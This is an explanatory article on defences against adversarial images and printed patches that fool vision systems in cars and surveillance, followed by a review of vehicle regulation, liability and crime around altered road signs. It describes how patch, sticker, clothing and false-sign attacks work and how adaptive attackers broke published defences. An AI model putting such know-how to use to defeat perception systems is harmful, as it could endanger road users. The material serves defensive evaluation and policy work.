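Some defences provably protect an image classifier against faint changes or a single patch, but only for some of the pictures tested. Most also make the software slower or less accurate on ordinary pictures. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a defence reliably stops printed patterns from fooling a production car or a complete surveillance system.

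The loss of accuracy matters because deliberate attacks seem to be rare. If a defence causes a car to misread one extra sign in a hundred, the car has that higher error rate on every journey but benefits from the defence only when someone attacks.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Engineers attack the network while they are training it, and adjust its weights so that it gives the correct label anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

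$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ is the network's weights.
- $x$ is a training picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs.
- $\delta$ is a change to the picture, and $S$ is the set of changes allowed, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps.
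- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's scores are.

The attacker maximises the loss by finding the most damaging allowed change, and the engineer chooses weights that minimise this worst-case loss. Software can't try every change, so it searches by taking repeated small steps along the gradient. To check whether this gets close to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were very similar, with no outliers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no worse change exists.

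Each step of the search for an attack needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search means training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. Once trained, the network runs no slower than any other of its size.

The loss of accuracy is easier to document. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. RobustBench is a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks, and its newest entries date from 2024. The table shows the share of pictures that the top models label correctly.

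| Test pictures | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8 steps | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8 steps | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4 steps | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On ImageNet, the most robust model makes more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A model that reads road signs might lose less, because signs are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's thousand categories, but Bunzel did not test one.

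A more serious problem for cars and cameras is that the training covers only the changes in $S$, which are usually faint and spread over the whole picture, while a printed pattern can change part of the picture by any amount. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a person detector that had been trained against changes of up to four brightness steps. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. In simulated scenes, the detector scored 93.7 on people in randomly patterned clothes and 6.0 on people in clothes designed to fool it.

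### A guarantee against faint changes

Unlike adversarial training, certified defences provide proof, within stated limits, that a particular picture is safe. One of the best known is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) strengthened its mathematical basis. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A faint change to the original shifts the whole set of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of their labels.

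The label is guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

- $R$ is the guaranteed radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.
- $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise (its standard deviation).
- $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the runner-up.
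- $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 0.9 it gives 1.28, and for 0.1 it gives −1.28.

With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

An attacker who completely repaints a patch of 30 by 30 pixels can change 2,700 colour values, three for each pixel, by up to 1 each. The size of the change can reach √2,700, or about 52, which is 81 times the guaranteed radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which exceeds the radius. To cover the whole patch at the same probabilities, the noise would have to be about 40 times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the picture. Randomised smoothing of this kind defends against faint changes to image files, but its guarantee does not cover stickers.

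Randomised smoothing takes a lot of computation and can't certify every picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% of unaltered pictures right. Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Labelling a picture without certifying a radius took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no label for 12% of pictures.

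### Covering the patch

A different approach suits patches better. If a patch has to fit inside a small area, software can cover that area and classify what remains. The difficulty is that nobody knows where the patch is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this with two rounds of masking, which work with any classifier:

1. The software covers one part of the picture with a blank square and classifies the rest. It repeats this for 36 positions, which overlap so that at least one square covers the whole patch, wherever it is.
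2. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each square that led to a minority label, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 squares as a second mask. If the label never changes, the software returns it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". Most of the 36 masked pictures still show the sticker and get that label, but the picture in which a square hides the sticker is labelled "stop". Because the sticker is already hidden there, adding a second square doesn't change the label, and "stop" passes the test. A wrong minority label fails because one of the second squares hides the sticker and changes the label back to "stop".

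This argument works only if the classifier can recognise the sign with any two squares covering it. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify a test picture by covering the clean version with every possible pair of squares and checking the classifier's label each time. If all the labels are correct, no single patch of the assumed size can change the result, whatever is printed on it and however much the attacker knows.

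The squares have to be much larger than the patch. For a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of a standard 224-pixel picture, each of the 36 squares is 64 pixels wide and covers 8%. With a transformer classifier, the defence certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against such a patch. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 84.8% to 83.9%, a far smaller loss than with adversarial training.

This defence is slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture, in which time a car at 30 mph travels nine metres. Using fewer, larger squares cut the time to 79 milliseconds, or about one metre of travel, but also lowered the certified share to 44.3%. These timings are from 2021, and newer or parallel processors would reduce them.

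The guarantee also depends on the size and number of patches. In a test on 500 pictures, 63.2% were certified against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. A guarantee for one patch might not have covered the 2017 attack on a stop sign, which used several stickers. PatchCleanser also protects only classifiers, not detectors. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several labels, but it still does not draw a box around each pedestrian, as a detector would.

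### Why road signs are harder

A speed-limit sign may become unrecognisable when two squares cover parts of it, even though a dog would still be recognisable. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. An ordinary classifier got 99.2% of the clean signs right, but the defence certified only 4.8% of them. With a smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because a 30, a 50 and an 80 look alike once a square hides the digits.

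The researchers then trained the classifier on signs that were already partly covered, mostly near the middle. This raised the certified share to 60.0%. The table shows the larger network's results on 2,000 test signs.

| Classifier and defence | Clean signs correct | Signs with a patch correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | None |
| Ordinary training, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
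| Training on covered signs, PatchCleanser | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Without the new training, the defence made the classifier slightly worse, even under attack. With the training, the classifier read more of the patched signs correctly, but its error rate on clean signs rose from 0.8% to 6.3%.

Whether the full defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. It raises accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on signs with a patch and lowers it by 5.5 on clean ones. If every error does equal harm, the defence reduces total harm only when more than 38% of signs carry a patch. A stronger attack would lower that threshold, but it would still be above 8% even if the undefended classifier misread every patched sign and the defended one read only the certified 60% correctly. An attacker may choose the most dangerous sign, so misreading an attacked sign may do more harm than an average error,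 but it would have to do far more to justify this defence on ordinary roads.

The researchers used only digital patches, which they designed to fool the classifier without its defence. An attacker who prepared for the masks could therefore lower the 85.7% figure, but could not lower the 60.0% figure as long as the patch was no larger than assumed.

### Faster masks, and pictures that already have a patch

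With 36 squares, PatchCleanser can need up to 666 classifications for one picture. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the work by masking the network's intermediate results instead of the picture, so the early layers don't have to run again for each mask. In *CertMask* (2025), Lyu, Lin and colleagues use a single round of masks, placed so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. They report certifying 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

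That figure should be treated with caution, because the paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the software then chooses the right label. If the masked pictures receive different labels, the software looks for a label that appears exactly six times, and returns the majority label if there is none. An attacker could try to design a patch that leaves a seventh masked picture with the correct label. There may then be no label that appears exactly six times, and the software can return the attacker's label if it is in the majority. Unless a further rule prevents this, the guarantee fails for such a patch.

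*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation. Researchers certify clean test pictures whose labels they know, but a car receives pictures that may already have a patch on them. If a patch has changed a picture's label, a PatchCleanser-style check on that picture must fail, because the label changes again when a square hides the patch. The car then can't tell an attack from a picture that is merely hard to recognise.

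MRCert uses up to four masks at once to detect whether a picture contains a patch and then certify the corrected label. It certified labels for 35.1% of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, while *PatchCURE* certified none. However, using more masks takes far more computation, because a set of 36 squares forms 666 combinations of up to two but 66,711 of up to four.

### When the attacker knows the defence

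Most published defences are supported only by evidence that they stopped particular attacks, not by proof. Many failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

Rounding shows why such a defence fails. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero and ordinary attack software can't use it to find adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, though, and the attacker can search for them by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding and using it as an approximate guide. If the defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average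 the gradient over many random draws, much as EOT averages over camera views.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, even though the designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. A designer has little reason to keep looking for a successful attack once a few have failed, but those attacks may have failed because they were badly adapted to the defence.

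Zhang and colleagues recently tested a defence for person detectors that caps the unusually large numbers patches tend to produce inside a network. Against patches of the usual size, the undefended detector had an average precision of 37, while the defended one stayed above 53. That advantage disappeared when the researchers made the patch one and a half times as wide and designed it to overcome the cap. The defended detector stayed above 60 at every size against patches designed without the cap in mind, so testing only those would have made the defence look effective.

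The group then printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern designed against several defended detectors at once. Two people wore them and turned in a full circle in front of a camera. The clothes hid them from the undefended detector in 96% of frames, and in at least 64% when the same detector had any one of nine defences. These included adversarial training, filters that blur or paint over suspicious areas, and a program trained to find patches. This is strong evidence against those defences, although the detector is an older design and the test did not involve a complete surveillance system.

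A fair test therefore has to assume that the attacker knows the defence and has designed the pattern to defeat it. The test should vary the size, shape and number of patches. It should also compare the model's errors on ordinary pictures with those of an undefended model, which Bunzel found that papers on robust models rarely do. For a car or a camera, the test also needs to use printed patterns and count errors per encounter. It should include a plain sticker of the same size to show how much of the effect comes from the pattern's design.

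### A detector that changes with every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this standard than most. Its defence makes small random changes to a detector's weights for every frame, producing ten slightly different detectors, and gives each a slightly different version of the picture. A pattern that fools one may not fool the others, and an attacker can't know in advance which ten the car will use. In the strictest tests, the attacker knew everything about the system except the random numbers.

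The software then has to combine the ten detectors' results. Keeping every box that any detector reports recovers hidden signs, but it also keeps all their false positives. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by using how much the detectors disagree to tell an attacked sign from an ordinary false positive.

Running ten detectors cut the processing speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4 on a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, so a car at 30 mph would travel 2.5 metres between frames instead of 0.2. The team therefore built a second mode that runs one detector and starts the others only when an object the car was tracking suddenly disappears. A lorry driving in front of a sign could also trigger them, but that would use more computing time without making the car brake.

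The on-demand mode misses any object the detector never found, because such an object can't vanish from the tracker. Many sticker attacks work only at some distances and would set off the alarm, but one that hid a sign for the entire approach would not. The defence also isn't designed to catch false signs, which have fooled production cars far more reliably than hidden signs have.

The team tested AdROD with printed patches and in a driving simulator, where the car stopped safely at a stop sign with a patch on it. AdROD did better than five other defences. The table compares the evidence for the recent defences.

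| Defence | What it protects | Did the test allow for an attacker who knows it? | Printed patterns? | Whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on covered signs, Saxena and colleagues | Sign classifier | Yes for the certified share, no for the measured attack | No | No |
| CertMask, Lyu and colleagues | Image classifier | Intended to, but the voting rule may leave a gap | No | No |
| MRCert, Zhou and colleagues | Image classifier | Yes, for one patch of limited size | No | No |
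| AdROD, Wu and colleagues | Detector in a car | Yes, except for the random numbers | Yes | In a simulator |
| Nine earlier defences, Zhang and colleagues | Person detector | Yes, for several of them | Yes, on clothes | No |

### Checks on what the model reports

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and check its outputs before the car acts on them. These checks take little computation and catch unintended errors as well as attacks, so they can be worth having even if nobody attacks.

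**Consistency over time.** A car might act on a sign only after detecting it in five frames in a row. This stops a false sign that appears in a single frame, and at 30 frames a second it delays the response by only about two metres of travel at 30 mph. It is much less effective against a good poster. The false speed limit that Ma and colleagues designed worked in 97.7% of frames in sunshine, so if frames were independent, it would work in all five frames of a given run about 89% of the time. The rule also helps anyone who wants to hide a real sign, because the car would never act on a sign detected only in every second frame. Keeping objects in memory after the detector loses them protects against hiding, but the car may then brake for a pedestrian who has already left the road.

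**Comparison with a map.** If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when a pattern hides the sign from its camera. But it will also stop needlessly if the city has removed the sign. When the sign and the map show different speed limits, a car that follows the lower one would ignore the taped sign that read 85, but it would still obey a false limit of 5 km/h and might brake hard in fast traffic. A car that always follows the map would ignore both false limits, but also every genuine temporary limit at roadworks. As a compromise, the car can treat a large, unexpected drop in the limit as doubtful and slow down gently while it checks other evidence, such as the speed of the traffic ahead.

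Software can estimate how much a picture resembles the training data and refuse to label one that looks too different. This may stop a garish patch, but it is less likely to stop a pattern that looks like an ordinary picture of a dog or a peacock. Attackers can also design patterns to get past the check. In 2017 work cited by Cohen and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

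False alarms are a bigger problem. Unusual things are common on roads and attacks are rare, so nearly all rejections would be false alarms, as with gun alerts. In a surveillance system, a person can check the rejected picture, but a driverless car has to act at once. Xiang and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier masking defence that only raises an alarm. That defence certified more pictures than PatchCleanser, up to 74.3%, but an attacker could keep it from ever giving a label.

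**Slowing down when uncertain** limits the harm from almost any error, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The simulated car that needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph would need less than seven from 20 mph. The stickers from Eykholt's group rarely hid a stop sign between 10 and 5 metres away, so a car that had slowed to 20 mph would usually detect it in time. But the car would need a reason to slow before it detected the sign, such as a junction on the map or a sign-shaped object it couldn't read.

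A car that slowed whenever its detections were uncertain would be tiresome to ride in and might cause rear-end collisions. Attackers could also obstruct traffic just by making the detections uncertain. Slowing gently limits the harm, while stopping completely in a lane of moving traffic can create a new hazard.

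## What do vehicle rules require of makers, and who is liable?

No major vehicle rule in force in December 2026 appears to require a test against adversarial examples. Most of the relevant rules instead require makers to assess risks, document what they did about them and show the result to an authority. Much therefore depends on how a maker's own engineers rate the threat. If a stranger alters a sign and someone gets hurt, the victim can claim full compensation from the carmaker under European law, provided the car was defective.

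### Rating an altered speed sign

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how engineers should analyse threats to a vehicle's security. They describe the damage an attack could do, work out how an attacker could cause it and rate how feasible that is. They then combine the ratings into a risk level and decide how to treat the risk. The UN's cybersecurity rule corresponds closely to this standard, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK body that approves vehicles.

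If someone alters a 35 mph sign with a patch so that a car reads it as 85 mph, the car could accelerate far above the limit and hit someone. The standard grades impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and a crash that could kill is severe.

Engineers can rate an attack's feasibility by giving points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. On a common scale, up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are illustrative.

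| What the attacker does | Time | Expertise | Inside knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a published alteration that fools this car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Designs a patch on public models and relies on transfer | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| Extracts the car's software and designs a patch for it | 17 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 40 | Very low |

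These points measure effort but leave out the chance of success and the attacker's motive. Most transferred hiding attacks on production cars failed, so "medium" may be too high a rating for the middle row, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack of this kind. But a rating can quickly go out of date. If a specialist spends months on the attack in the bottom row and then publishes the pattern, the attack belongs in the top row for everyone else.

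The risk level runs from 1 to 5. In a typical matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium and 2 at very low. A moderate impact gives 3, 2 and 1 at the same levels.

| What the attacker does | Driver assistance, if the driver brakes in time (moderate impact) | Automated driving, with no driver (severe impact) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a published alteration | 3 | 5 |
| Relies on transfer | 2 | 4 |
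| Extracts the software | 1 | 2 |

The two columns differ only because of an assumption about the driver. In McAfee's test, the driver knew the sign was false and braked, while the operator in Tempe was looking at a phone. An engineer who assumes that some drivers will be looking at their phones should rate the impact as severe in both columns.

### What to do about the risk

A maker can avoid a risk by dropping the feature, reduce it, share it with an insurer or supplier, or retain it. For driver assistance, the maker can reduce this risk inexpensively by having the driver confirm any increase in the speed limit. If the maker then retains the remaining risk, the standard requires it to write down why.

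A driverless taxi has no driver to confirm the speed limit. If it followed the lower of the sign's limit and the map's, it would be protected from the false 85 but not from a false 5 km/h. That sign could make the taxi brake hard and the vehicle behind run into it, so the engineers have to analyse this different kind of damage. The crash is likely to be less severe, so at medium feasibility the risk might be 2 or 3. Slowing gently would lower the risk further.

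People outside the company might not reach the same ratings. One competent team could rate a patch 2 and another could rate it 4 without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### Does the altered sign fall between standards?

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a camera or a detector reads a faded 3 as an 8. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from 2024, covers safety risks from AI components in road vehicles, including risks from gaps in the training data.

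Suppose the 3 on a speed sign looks like an 8. ISO 21448 applies if the sun faded it, and probably also if a child put a sticker on it for fun. If someone put tape there to mislead cars, it is a threat under ISO/SAE 21434. The car's model makes the same mistake in all three cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant to how engineers train and test it.

On paper, the rules cover altered signs. A gap is more likely to arise inside a company, between its security engineers and its perception team. Security engineers mostly deal with networks, software updates and encryption keys, and may have no say in how a detector is trained. The perception team can retrain the detector, but may leave deliberate tricks off its list of hazards because they count as a security matter. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority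 RDW, Gao found that ISO/SAE 21434 isn't detailed enough about attacks on perception.

One practical answer is for both teams to list the altered sign. Ordinary stickers can also lower a detector's score, so a perception team that tests thoroughly for them and for dirt will find some of the weaknesses an attacker would use.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires that bears on an altered sign |
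|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 (cybersecurity) | In force | A documented risk assessment, the maker's own tests and sample tests by the authority |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Pending until at least late January 2027 | A safety case that the authority reviews |
| US federal safety standards | No standard for automated driving | Nothing specific before sale |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but not yet fully in force | Authorisation against general safety principles |
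| China's GB 44495-2024 (cybersecurity) | In force for new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 | Set security tests, apparently none with altered signs |

Both UN regulations belong to a system in which an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. The EU, Japan and South Korea, among others, use this system. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to this kind of approval law.

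### The UN cybersecurity rule

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires each maker to hold a certificate for its security management, valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the maker must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that considers every threat listed in the annex and "any other relevant risk". The authority must refuse approval if the maker left out a listed threat or didn't test its protections enough.

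Two entries on the list come close to covering an altered sign. One is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". The other is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Neither entry mentions cameras, road signs or machine learning.

The protections paired with these threats suggest that the drafters had tampering with a vehicle's systems and data in mind. Against interference with sensors, the regulation prescribes security controls for "systems that have remote access", which would not stop a poster from misleading a camera. Elsewhere it suggests "correlating the data from different sources of information", which could help a car reject a false sign, but this advice appears beside entries about falsified mileage and driving records.

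So it is unclear whether the list covers an altered sign. A maker could point out that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and that a road sign is not such a component. An authority could reply that a patch manipulates what a sensor collects, and that tests on production cars have made the risk relevant in any case. The authority's argument seems stronger. Gao calls the regulation's coverage of attacks on sensors "somewhat limited" and finds that the UN's rule on automated lane keeping does not explicitly address them.

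The authority must also test a vehicle, but only by sampling, with a focus on risks that the assessment rated as high. In the worked example, the authority therefore has a reason to test the maker's protections against the altered sign if the maker rates it 4, but may never test them if the maker rates it 2, although it is free to.

After approval, the maker must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. It must also make it possible to analyse attempted attacks from vehicle data. The camera image would be the most useful record of an altered sign, but the regulation doesn't specify which data to keep.

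### The UN rule on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules consist of a regulation that binds the countries applying it and a parallel template that countries such as the US, China and Canada can each decide whether to adopt.

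In its formal notice, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to the binding text. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will become UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which conflicts with the notice.

The regulation centers on the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. For the altered sign, a maker might claim that no single sign can make the car speed. It could argue that the car never exceeds the speed limit on its map unless a second source confirms a higher one, and it could offer test-track drives past altered signs as evidence.

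The maker does not have to choose that evidence. Japan's representative said the drafts rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. But regulators do audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Experiments with altered signs have been published for nearly a decade, so a maker would struggle to argue that such signs are unforeseeable.

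Whether the human benchmark covers deliberate attacks will depend largely on how makers apply it. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them compare the system with data on real drivers or with a description of how a good driver behaves, without favouring either. Crash data on real drivers include few deliberately altered signs, if any, so the first approach would reveal little about such attacks. Under the second, an engineer can ask what a careful driver would do on seeing a strange poster. The driver would ignore it, so a car that brakes hard for it falls short of the benchmark.

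The guidance is also unclear about what makers should report. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them report "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (an ECU is one of the car's control computers). Makers could reasonably disagree about whether this includes a poster that misleads the computer without damaging it.

These texts don't cover driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) does, and it leaves responsibility with the driver, who is supposed to make up for the system's limits. The same assumption lowered the risk level in the left-hand column of the worked example. It affects many cars, because since July 2024 the EU has required nearly all new ones to have a system that alerts the driver to the speed limit, usually by reading signs, or slows the car.

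The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles combine performance tests with documents from the maker showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Gao found that the rules don't thoroughly address resistance to adversarial attacks.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the US, makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly steps in after a defect appears. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the proposed UN regulation, including whether it would conflict with American standards or hold back innovation. The US can adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it can't.

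Other federal work points towards fewer requirements. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes a request for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve safety. NHTSA also wants to renew its crash reporting rule for three years in a lighter form. The rule covers automated driving and more capable driver assistance, so the agency could learn of a crash caused by a false sign if someone recognised the cause.

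The plainest official mention of the problem is in voluntary American guidance. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity best practices list modified road signs and deliberately caused false positives in machine learning among the sensor risks that makers should consider.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't require a test with altered signs, but detailed regulations could add one. The government has been aiming to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

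China goes furthest in prescribing tests. Its mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, sets out test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and stored data, but none for altered road signs. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that its rule on automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. A Chinese rule might therefore be the first to specify a test with misleading signs, though the representative is not reported to have promised one.

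### Who pays when a stranger causes the crash?

Suppose a poster makes a driverless taxi brake hard, a van hits it from behind and the taxi's passenger is hurt. Whoever put up the poster is liable, but the passenger may never find that person, who may have no money. The van's driver may share the blame for following too closely. The passenger's lawyer will probably also consider a claim against the company that made the taxi.

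In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive treats software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage, that does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, though the maker can try to recover the money from the attacker.

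The dispute will then be about whether the car was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account, so a maker that never assessed altered signs under UN Regulation No. 155 would be in a weak position. Mobileye replied to McAfee that a person could have misread the taped sign too. That argument would be a decent defence in court, but it would not work if the car had followed a poster that no person would obey.

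A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence seems very unlikely to succeed for stickers on signs, which researchers have written about since 2017, and more likely to succeed for a method nobody had imagined. If the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the case, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely.

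A driver's own carelessness can still reduce that driver's compensation. This matters most with driver assistance, where the driver is responsible for watching the road. The driver's mistake would not reduce the compensation of a pedestrian hit by the same car.

In Great Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then pursue the maker or the attacker. This helps victims of an attack, who can be paid without having to explain how a detector works.

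American product liability is mostly state law. A victim usually has to show that a safer design was reasonable or that the car was less safe than consumers expect. The maker may argue that the attacker's act broke the chain of cause and effect. Courts tend to accept that argument only when the act was unforeseeable, and each published experiment on altered signs makes that harder to claim. A maker's own threat analysis could also hurt its defense. If the maker rated the risk 4 and did nothing, the victim's lawyer will want to use that rating in court. That might tempt a company to rate risks lower, although a low rating that proves wrong would look bad too.

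### Is altering a sign a crime?

Altering a real traffic sign is already an offence in many places, whether or not a car's cameras detect it. California, for example, forbids people to attach any material, even a strip of tape, to an official traffic sign without authority.

The law is harder to apply to a poster that only a machine mistakes for a sign. California also bans unofficial signs in view of a road if they imitate or resemble official ones, or attempt to direct traffic. Most people in the study of generated pictures did not mistake the pictures for real signs, so such a poster may not count as resembling one. A prosecutor could still argue that it attempts to direct traffic, but lawmakers wrote such rules with human drivers in mind.

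England and Wales have a broader offence that may fit better. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, it is a crime to place anything on or over a road, or to interfere with traffic signs, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The court must also consider what the accused knew, so someone who had read that a picture of a ghost makes cars brake could not argue in defence that other people might see no danger in it. A poster on private land beside the road might fall outside the offence.

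If someone dies, prosecutors can bring more serious charges such as manslaughter. They would have to prove that the pattern caused the crash, which could be difficult if the attacker has taken it down and the car kept no image of it. Good vehicle records would therefore help convict attackers as well as settle claims.

### Test for tricks, or count the crashes?

Some people want regulators to test specific abilities before a car goes on the road. Others would judge the whole vehicle by whether it crashes less than human drivers do.

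In its comments on the UN template, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) argued for enforceable standards and independent checks. It warned that a safety case could otherwise become a paperwork exercise in which the maker alone decides what is safe enough. In its survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it. The question was about detecting vehicles, people and objects as well as a human would, so the result doesn't show that people want tests against deliberate tricks.

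Those who prefer the crash record can point out that it counts every cause of harm in proportion to how often it occurs. Deliberate attacks seem to be rare, and money spent on resisting them could go to fixing faults that already happen, such as driving past school buses. A test can even make cars worse at reading ordinary signs, if makers pass it with a defence that has that effect. A fixed set of test patterns would also become less useful over time, because makers would train on those patterns and attackers would use others.

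Deaths are too rare for crash records to show quickly whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the US are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Less severe crashes are more common, so they can be compared sooner. Waymo's published comparisons show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven, because a count of crashes means little without them.

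But even a perfect record of past crashes could miss a weakness that few people have exploited. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car meets a misleading sign on one in a million ten-mile trips and that one in a thousand of those encounters is fatal. That is 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 1% of the rate for human drivers, and no crash record would reveal it. If someone then published a pattern that worked on the whole fleet and such signs became a thousand times as common, the rate would rise to 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate, without any change to the car.

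That is a good reason to have some test, but not to make approval depend on a score against one set of patterns. An independent laboratory could drive the finished car past altered signs, false signs and signs with ordinary stickers, and count dangerous manoeuvres per encounter. It could change the selection each year without announcing it. A maker whose car failed would have to fix the problem or explain in its safety case why the risk is acceptable. These drives would cost little compared with developing a car, and the authority could compare the results with the maker's own rating.

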